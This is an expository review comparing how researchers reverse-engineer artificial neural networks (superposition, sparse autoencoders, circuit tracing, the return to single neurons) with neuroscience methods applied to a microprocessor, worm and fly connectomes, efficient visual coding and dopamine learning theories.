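Early attempts to understand neural networks by finding what each neuron responds to gave confusing results. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for understanding a network.

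The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activity extends in that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the feature is read without error. If two features are present, each of them reads 0.5 and the third reads 0, so the readings are weaker but still identify the right features. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. That is plausible for language,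 since most sentences cover only a few of the topics a network can represent.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own might still represent features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. With two features and two neurons, for example, each neuron would then respond to both features, even though the features' directions are perpendicular.

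To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It receives the activations $x$ of the original network and tries to rebuild them from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Training it means reducing

$$\Big\| x - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$, which is never negative, is how strongly the feature is present. The first part measures the error in the copy. The second part charges for every feature used, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

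Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including separate ones for DNA sequences and legal language. The company's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* described the next main obstacle to understanding large models as "engineering rather than science". The image model InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at various angles, with gaps between those angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder found features that fill some of the gaps.

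The copies are imperfect, though, and what they leave out affects the model's performance. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's copies, GPT-4's loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Tracing circuits in a working language model

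In 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show. It published the method alongside a set of case studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and drew the result as a graph.

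In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active first and then leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as a separate step, since a model that had memorised the answer would have had no such step to change.

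The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of the model anyone understands.

Reverse engineering has also found a possible parallel with the mind. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a small set of representations that a model can put into words when asked and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. They compare this to the difference between thoughts people can report and processing they cannot, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

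### The return to single neurons

By late 2026, some researchers thought the field had given up on neurons too early. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the original evidence for superposition was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find that evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah saw that a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would put it back together. He now reports that none do.

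Cammarata proposes instead that neurons branch out as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A similar project he started at OpenAI in 2023 put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7 per cent, though with older tools and an older model.

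Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. If "related" is defined loosely enough, almost any mixture could count as one job. A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts what it will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such descriptions for neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so they also ran a harder test, in which they switched a neuron off and then put back activations guessed from its description alone. When the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

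In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually meant altering many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

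Some evidence still supports the older view. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with combinations of neurons chosen to capture as much of the variation in activity as possible. The combinations explained the network more fully and were easier for people to interpret. But AlexNet dates from 2012, and part of Cammarata's argument is that newer designs have cleaner neurons.

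Even if every neuron had one clear job, a model might still be hard to explain. Tigges and colleagues showed that their model could do without the weakest 92 per cent of the activations they tested, with a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000, and the largest about 286,000. A full explanation of how a large model chooses a single word could therefore require hundreds of thousands of neuron descriptions, far too many to pass the test of compactness, even if each one was short.

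In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as compact a description as the features from sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. Using neurons would save researchers from training a substitute that might differ from the original. It may also be possible to group the neurons into something smaller.

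### Assumptions that nobody has proved

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, lists several of the field's working assumptions as open problems. One is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions and that a network combines features by adding them. Sparse autoencoders depend on this hypothesis because they rebuild activations by adding up directions. A 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, says "it's back to the drawing board" if representations turn out not to be linear.

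*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that directions in a network's activations simply stand for features. If they did, adding more of a direction should produce more of the same feature. Hewitt found a single direction that produced four different behaviours in a language model, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found two directions that each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated third. He searched for these directions deliberately, so the model may not normally use them. He replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" direction that would exclude them, and he accepts that some features may still be linear.

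Superposition is still a hypothesis, and it may apply to some parts of a network and not others. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in this stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where overlap would cause too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and superposition could still occur in the residual stream.

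Overlap in the stream would still make it hard to read a network's weights like a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two features which are never active together may appear strongly connected just because they share space in the stream. Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would therefore have to sort the real connections from the accidental ones.

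Sharkey and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, and the patterns they find may not match the steps by which the network computes. The same doubt applies to circuits. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field has no clear account of what a circuit is or where one ends and the next begins. This hardly matters in the network that adds modulo 113, because the five frequencies separate neatly and deleting one leaves the others intact. In a large language model, where hundreds of thousands of neurons may contribute to one word, researchers could agree on every measurement but disagree on how many circuits they had found.

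## How much has been learned by taking brains apart?

Neuroscientists have far less data than researchers who study artificial networks, and many see this as their main difficulty. They expect that a full record of the brain's parts, wiring and activity would let them work out how it operates. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this expectation on a microprocessor, which gave them as much data as they wanted and which engineers already understood.

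### Neuroscience on a computer chip

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The map was accurate enough for a simulated chip to start up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as an animal's behaviours and the transistors as its neurons.

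Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds is built from smaller adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would have uncovered at least some of this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording first used an algorithm to sort some of the chip's transistors by their connections. It found several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. They then disabled the transistors one at a time, by jamming each in the "on" position, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. These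 transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add, which that game happened to need while starting up, but a neuroscientist might conclude from this result that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

Next, Jonas and Kording looked for tuning, the relation between a neuron's firing and some feature of a stimulus. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness, much as neurons in the visual system are, but the five they showed had no direct role in setting the brightness. The activity of these transistors and the brightness probably both changed from one stage of the game to another.

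Other methods also gave results that resembled brain data. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but larger groups were far from independent. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the activity of another, correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but knowing that those two signals exist does not explain how the chip adds.

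### Would better methods have worked?

Jonas and Kording blamed the methods and thought the chip could still be understood. They suggested controlling the chip's code, because a lesion is easier to interpret when the chip repeats the same sum. They also thought theory would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. These are reasons to look for general principles as well as to run better experiments.

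Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried to improve on single lesions. Suppose that two neurons back each other up, so that a network scores 100 with either or both and 0 with neither. Removing one neuron changes nothing, and single lesions suggest that neither matters. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It imagines adding the parts to the network in every possible order, and averages how much each part changes the score when it arrives:

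$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of parts, $S$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the network's score with only those parts working. In the example, whichever neuron comes first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 50.

Fakhar and Hilgetag applied this method to a small network that played Space Invaders. Deleting its neuron 0 barely affected the score, yet deleting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single deletion. Neuron 0 turned out to have the most influence of all when measured by Shapley values, which resolved the contradiction. But even 30 parts allow more than a billion combinations, so they had to sample. A ranking also shows only which parts matter, so they had to investigate separately what the parts did.

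Many of the differences between a chip and a brain make the chip an easier test, since it has no random noise and far fewer kinds of parts. Brains also keep working when their circuits change, and *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) describes evidence that the mechanisms behind this resilience make Granger causality fail.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes artificial neural networks as a test bed that is closer to the brain. The network that adds modulo 113 would be a good candidate, because researchers know its algorithm and could check whether a method from neuroscience finds the five frequencies. The test would also need a definition of success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as a summary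 of a computation that is both faithful and economical. A transistor map that can run Donkey Kong is faithful but not economical.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The brain's equivalent of the transistor map is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome of a whole animal, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Later researchers filled gaps in the map, but Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of the neurons were still unknown.

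In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how well the wiring predicts the way signals travel. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms while recording other neurons in the head, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. They compared the responses with a simulation based on the connectome. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, but the simulation predicted the sizes of the responses worse than guessing the average every time. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the data improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

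Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since provided a draft of a second map, which covers one family of these chemical signals. Simulations that combine the worm's neurons with its body and surroundings can now reproduce basic behaviours, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

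### The fly's wiring and the fly's task

The fruit fly has a much larger brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in one adult female. A month earlier, a group using older maps of parts of the fly's visual system had published perhaps the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram can help explain a computation.

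Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network in which each of 45,669 neurons stood for a real one. The voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ follows a simple rule:

$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j w_{ij}\max(0, V_j) + e_i$$

The neuron's voltage drifts towards its resting value $V_i^{\text{rest}}$ at a speed that depends on $\tau_i$, while other neurons raise or lower it and $e_i$ adds the input from light reaching the eye. The connectome supplies most of each weight $w_{ij}$. Between the same two types of cell, the weight is proportional to the number of synapses, but nobody had measured how strong a single synapse is. Lappalainen and colleagues gave all cells of a type the same properties, which reduced the unknown numbers to 734. Without the wiring, they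 would have had to estimate more than a million.

They found the 734 numbers by gradient descent, training the network to detect motion in video clips without using any recordings of neural activity. Then they compared the trained models with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Scientists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and the combined prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion.

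The researchers then tested the network without the training and without the full wiring. The network with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the preferences for light and dark, but did badly on the direction of motion. The network with training but only a rough map of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. Predicting the responses to motion therefore required both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

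Even together, these did not always determine the answer. Of 50 trained models, some had a T4c cell that preferred upward motion, as in real flies, and others had one that preferred downward motion. The first group's average error on the task was 5.297 and the second's was 5.316, a difference of less than half a per cent. A recording from T4c was enough to rule out the second group and to identify the correct behaviour of two types of cell that feed into it.

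Sparse wiring probably helped. In a separate simulation, Lappalainen and colleagues pretended not to know the connection strengths in artificial networks that read handwritten digits, and tried to recover each neuron's activity from the wiring and the task. The typical correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when four-fifths did. Brains are sparsely connected, so the method may extend to other circuits if researchers know what those circuits do. In this case, decades of research had established that the circuit detects motion.

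Predicting what some circuits do may require less information beyond their wiring. An earlier, untrained model of the whole fly brain predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes this result and also runs the wiring of the brain and nerve cord inside a simulated body. A pathway generally carried a signal if it provided at least about 2 per cent of its target's input. The failures occurred because the wiring diagram omitted an electrical synapse and the brain's ongoing activity. These behaviours may be easier to predict because they depend on fairly direct routes from sense organs to muscles.

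### From flies towards people

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes comprehensive simulation of mouse and human brains as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest detailed map of mammalian cortex, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The researchers had also recorded many of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can check predictions from the wiring against the recorded activity.

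Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even a perfect twin might leave scientists where Jonas and Kording began, with a simulation that behaves correctly but that they cannot explain. It would still be valuable because they could do experiments on it that they cannot do on a person.

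How much wiring a model needs may depend on what it is meant to predict. *Modeling the influences of non-local connectomic projections on geometrically constrained cortical dynamics* (Fulcher, 2026) describes a mathematical model of the cortex as a continuous sheet with some long-range connections added. In the model, these connections strongly affected responses to a stimulus within milliseconds, but made little difference to slow spontaneous activity over several seconds. A theory of the slow activity could therefore leave out most of the connectome.

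### Single neurons and populations

For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists tried to find out what individual neurons respond to. In her talk with Webb, Miolane traces this programme from Edgar Adrian's finding that hanging heavier weights from a frog's muscle made a sensory neuron fire more often, to the discovery of a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Her reasons for moving on are that the human brain has more than 80 billion neurons, too many to catalogue, and that many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, as neurons in artificial networks often do.

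Such neurons can still carry clear information together. Imagine two that each respond to both colour and shape, with these firing rates in spikes per second:

| Stimulus | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, straight | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Grey, curved | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Red, straight | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Red, curved | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

If neuron A fires at 15, the line could be grey and curved or red and straight. But the sum of the two neurons' firing rates depends only on colour, and the difference depends only on shape. An experimenter who studied either neuron alone would find its responses confusing.

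In *Two views on the cognitive brain*, Barack and Krakauer describe two kinds of explanation that neuroscientists use, often without saying so. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by specific neurons that process signals and pass them along specific connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by movement within a space of possible patterns of activity in a population of neurons, or by transformations between such spaces. In this view, the identity of the individual neurons is secondary. Barack and Krakauer argue that the Sherringtonian view lacks the resources to explain cognition.

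The Hopfieldian view suits the search for general principles because a brain and an artificial network could share a pattern of population activity, such as the doughnut shape that Miolane studies, even if they are wired differently. But the six signals that Jonas and Kording extracted from the chip also described population activity, and they explained little. Researchers who find such a pattern still need to explain what the system does with it.

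The fly model is evidence for the Sherringtonian view, at least for vision. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged their cell types into three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as the untrained model's. But Barack and Krakauer's argument is about cognition, and detecting motion is very different from planning or reasoning.

### Does the simplicity come from the modeller?

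The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta raises a more general doubt in her 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted*. Brains are so complicated that scientists have to simplify them to study them at all. Chirimuuta warns that the simple structure of a successful model may therefore come from the scientists rather than from the brain. In a podcast interview with Cooperrider (2026), *Why the brain is not a computer*, she discussed three ways of simplifying: analogy, mathematics, and reducing a system to its parts. The most influential analogy compares the brain to a computer.

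Her objection is serious for anyone looking for principles that cover both brains and networks. If researchers describe both with the same equations and leave out whatever doesn't fit, they may find similarities they created themselves. The fly model is partly protected against this, because a convenient simplification could easily have failed to match the 26 studies. However, many of those studies used flashes and moving edges, which are simplified versions of what a fly sees. The model may work partly because the experiments removed the same complications it leaves out.

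The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the engineering concepts themselves. In *Brains beyond computers* (2026), he points out that a brain, unlike a machine, was not designed by anyone for a purpose. This makes it risky to assign a circuit a single task, and Lappalainen and colleagues acknowledge that motion detection is only one of many things the fly's visual system does. But natural selection can favour flies that detect motion well, so it is still reasonable to ask what a circuit contributes to survival.

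### Does the brain have separable parts?

Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *The Entangled Brain* (2022) that the brain does not divide into parts with their own functions. In his view, emotion, perception and action arise from interactions among many regions, and a region's contribution depends on what the others are doing. If he is right, combining separate descriptions of each region would not explain the whole brain.

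Lesions provide some support. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to one brain region disrupts a behaviour and damage to a second region partly or completely restores it. Someone who saw only the first lesion would conclude that the first region was necessary for the behaviour. Dorkenwald and colleagues also note that recordings from flies show sensory and motor information across nearly the whole brain.

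Other evidence suggests that the division into parts is at least partly real. Emmons found that the worm's wiring falls into ten communities that correspond to broad categories of behaviour, although pathways from different senses converge throughout the network. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that modelled activity in the fly's brain split into small, largely independent circuits, even though short paths link almost any two neurons, which might seem to favour Pessoa. Stimulating one circuit in the model had little effect on neurons outside it.

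That result comes from a model based on wiring, and a model of this kind predicted real signals poorly in the worm. Researchers could test the result by stimulating the fly's neurons and measuring how far the effects spread, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm. If the effects spread widely, the case for studying circuits one at a time would be weaker, but a general theory might still be possible, as it is for gases.

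## Can a neural code be derived from the problem it solves?

Lappalainen and colleagues used the wiring and task of neurons in a fly to predict what the neurons do. In an optimality explanation, theorists try to make such predictions without the wiring, by calculating the best way to do the task. They have used this approach to derive neural codes, the rules that relate events in the world to the activity of neurons.

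### Fitting the world into a narrow range

Each large monopolar cell in a fly's eye receives signals from a few cells that detect light from the same small patch of the world. It responds with a smoothly varying voltage instead of spikes, and every contrast, from deep shadow to glare, has to fit between that voltage's minimum and maximum. Noise also makes nearly equal voltages indistinguishable.

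Suppose that contrast runs from 0 to 100 and that the cell has only four distinguishable voltages. In the scenes this fly sees, 10 per cent of contrasts are below 25, 40 per cent are between 25 and 50, another 40 per cent are between 50 and 75, and 10 per cent are above 75. If each voltage covers a quarter of the scale, the cell spends 80 per cent of its time on the middle two and wastes much of its range. Claude Shannon's measure of information, entropy, puts a number on the waste:

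$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is how often the cell uses voltage $i$. The result is 1.72 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Using each voltage a quarter of the time would give 2 bits, the most that four voltages can carry. To achieve this, the voltages should cover contrasts of 0–34, 34–50, 50–66 and 66–100, with finer divisions where contrasts are common.

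Bialek derives the general rule for a smoothly varying voltage, assuming that the noise is small and does not depend on the light. The best response to a contrast $c$, measured from the minimum voltage, is

$$g(c) = (V_{\max} - V_{\min}) \int_{c_{\min}}^{c} P(c')\, dc'$$

where $P$ describes how common each contrast is. The integral is the cumulative distribution, or the share of contrasts that are no higher than $c$. In the example, a contrast of 25 should produce 10 per cent of the full response, a contrast of 50 should produce half, and a contrast of 75 should produce 90 per cent.

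Laughlin (1981) tested this rule in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*. He built an electronic light detector that matched the field of view and colour sensitivity of the fly's light-sensitive cells, and used it to scan natural scenes. He also measured the peak voltage of the monopolar cells in response to flashes. The cells' response curve closely followed the cumulative distribution from the scenes. Bialek stresses that the theory had no free parameters, so Laughlin could not have adjusted it to improve the match.

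The rule also predicts that a neuron's response curve should shift at dusk. Every surface dims by about the same factor, so the distribution of brightness shifts on a logarithmic scale without changing shape, and the curve should shift with it. Bialek reports that many kinds of visual neuron behave roughly like this. But the rule ignores time, and natural light changes quickly. In later work on blowflies, van Hateren wrote that theoretical models of early vision performed worse than real visual systems under the large swings in outdoor light. An optimal code should do at least as well as the real one, so those models must have left out something important about the light or the cells. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) adds a further complication by reporting that context changes how a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly depends on contrast.

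### Why visual cortex has edge detectors

In the visual cortex of mammals, neurons known as simple cells respond best to an edge or bar with a particular position, angle and width. In 1996, Olshausen and Field derived cells like these from a short statement of a problem, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They described a small patch of a photograph, $I$, as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, each present with strength $a_i$. Their procedure looked for patterns that minimise

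$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. The constant $\sigma$ sets the scale. The sparse autoencoders that researchers now use on language models combine the same two parts.

One penalty they tried was $S(a) = \ln(1 + a^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, two patterns of strength 1 each have a total penalty of 2 ln 2, about 1.39. A single pattern of strength 1.41 has the same total squared activity but a penalty of only ln 3, about 1.10. The penalty therefore favours sparse descriptions, which use a few patterns strongly rather than many weakly.

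Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten nature photographs taken in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become short edges and bars at various positions, angles and widths. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells well but not exactly. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells.

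Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Principal components analysis, which finds the patterns that capture the most variation between patches, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, most of which didn't resemble what any known cell in the cortex responds to. Rebuilding images economically is therefore not enough to produce edge detectors, and sparseness matters. Olshausen and Field also trained their system on artificial images made from scattered pixels or striped gratings, and it recovered those pixels or gratings. The edges must have come from the photographs, since the same procedure found something else when the images had no edges.

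The theory did not explain why some simple cells respond only to movement in one direction, or what cells further along the visual pathway do. It is also unclear how the cortex could learn this way, because each change to a pattern depends on the error left over by all the patterns together, and a single synapse may not have access to that error. This second problem is less damaging, because an optimality explanation does not depend on how a system reached the solution.

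Edge detectors also appear in the first layer of AlexNet and many other artificial networks that learn to classify photographs. AlexNet's designers chose the size of its detectors but did not design them to respond to edges. They trained the network to name the object in each picture, with no penalty on the activity of its units.

### Dopamine and the error in a prediction

The third case is about learning. Dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain send signals to many other parts of the brain, and researchers had long known that they were linked to reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from these neurons in monkeys with temporal difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s.

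The problem is to predict $V$, the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. A correct prediction has to be consistent from one moment to the next. What the animal expects now should equal, on average, the reward it receives now plus what it expects a moment later. The difference between the two is the reward prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

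Here $r$ is the reward received and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In the experiment, a light told a monkey to touch a lever, and touching it earned a drop of juice. If the juice is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, the formula gives:

| Event | $r$ | $V$(next) | $V$(now) | $\delta$ | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst of spikes |
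| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst of spikes |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Firing drops below its usual rate |

The last row is the most impressive because the drop came more than a second after the light, just when the juice was due. Nothing happened then, so the neurons could not have been responding to the juice itself.

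The error also drives learning. After each trial, the prediction moves by a fraction of $\delta$. If that fraction is a tenth, the first drop of juice raises the prediction from 0 to 0.1, the next error is 0.9, and the error keeps shrinking until the juice is fully predicted. This explains blocking, in which a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The rat already expects the food, so there is no error to learn from.

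Sutton and Barto had partly based their method on how animals learn, so its success with animal behaviour was not a wholly independent test, but the recordings from dopamine neurons were new evidence. The model's account of timing was weaker, because predicting juice at a particular moment required a separate internal signal for every moment after the light. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods.

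### Optimists and pessimists

Computer scientists later found that artificial learners often do better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. One way to do this is to use many predictors that differ in how much weight they give to positive errors, when the reward is larger than predicted, and negative errors, when it is smaller. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor that weights all errors equally settles at 5. One that gives positive errors three times the weight settles at 7.5, where the weighted errors balance ($3 \times (10 - 7.5) = 7.5 - 0$), and one that gives negative errors three times the weight settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 would then produce a negative error in the predictor at 7.5, a positive error in the one at 2.5 and no error in the one at 5.

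Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. Dopamine neurons switched from firing less than usual to firing more at different amounts. If they all signalled the same error, they should have switched at about the same amount. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired more than usual and 10 fired less. The differences were stable between one half of the trials and the other, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

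The theory, which came from machine learning, also predicted that neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones would be the optimistic ones, and Dabney and colleagues found this too. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), a summary for general readers, explains that the researchers could also reconstruct the range of rewards from the neurons' firing rates.

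*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported that neurons in one frontal region also differ in optimism, and that a neuron optimistic about one set of pictures tends to be optimistic about another. But differences between neurons may not always help an animal predict rewards accurately. In the model that *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* fitted to neural recordings, the neurons that project to some regions consistently underestimated rewards.

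### Does dopamine signal causes instead?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine does not signal reward prediction errors at all. They propose that animals learn backwards. An animal that receives a reward searches its memory for what came before, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the central calculation, which compares how strongly the animal remembers a cue when rewards arrive with how strongly it remembers the cue in general:

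$$\text{association} = M_{\text{at rewards}} - M_{\text{baseline}}$$

If the memory of a tone has an average strength of 0.8 when rewards arrive and 0.2 overall, its association with reward is the difference, 0.6. A tone that sounds constantly has a high overall average, so its association with reward is weak.

This theory reproduces many of the classic findings, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two theories' predictions differ. In one, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds. The first drops were the most surprising, so the prediction error should have started high and fallen slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth did not seem to come from slowly learning to like sugar.

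In another test, the mice learned that a reward came 3 seconds after a tone. The researchers then permanently changed the delay to 9 seconds. The prediction-error theory implies that dopamine should drop at 3 seconds, when the expected reward fails to arrive, but the researchers saw no drop. They did see one in a separate experiment in which the reward never came.

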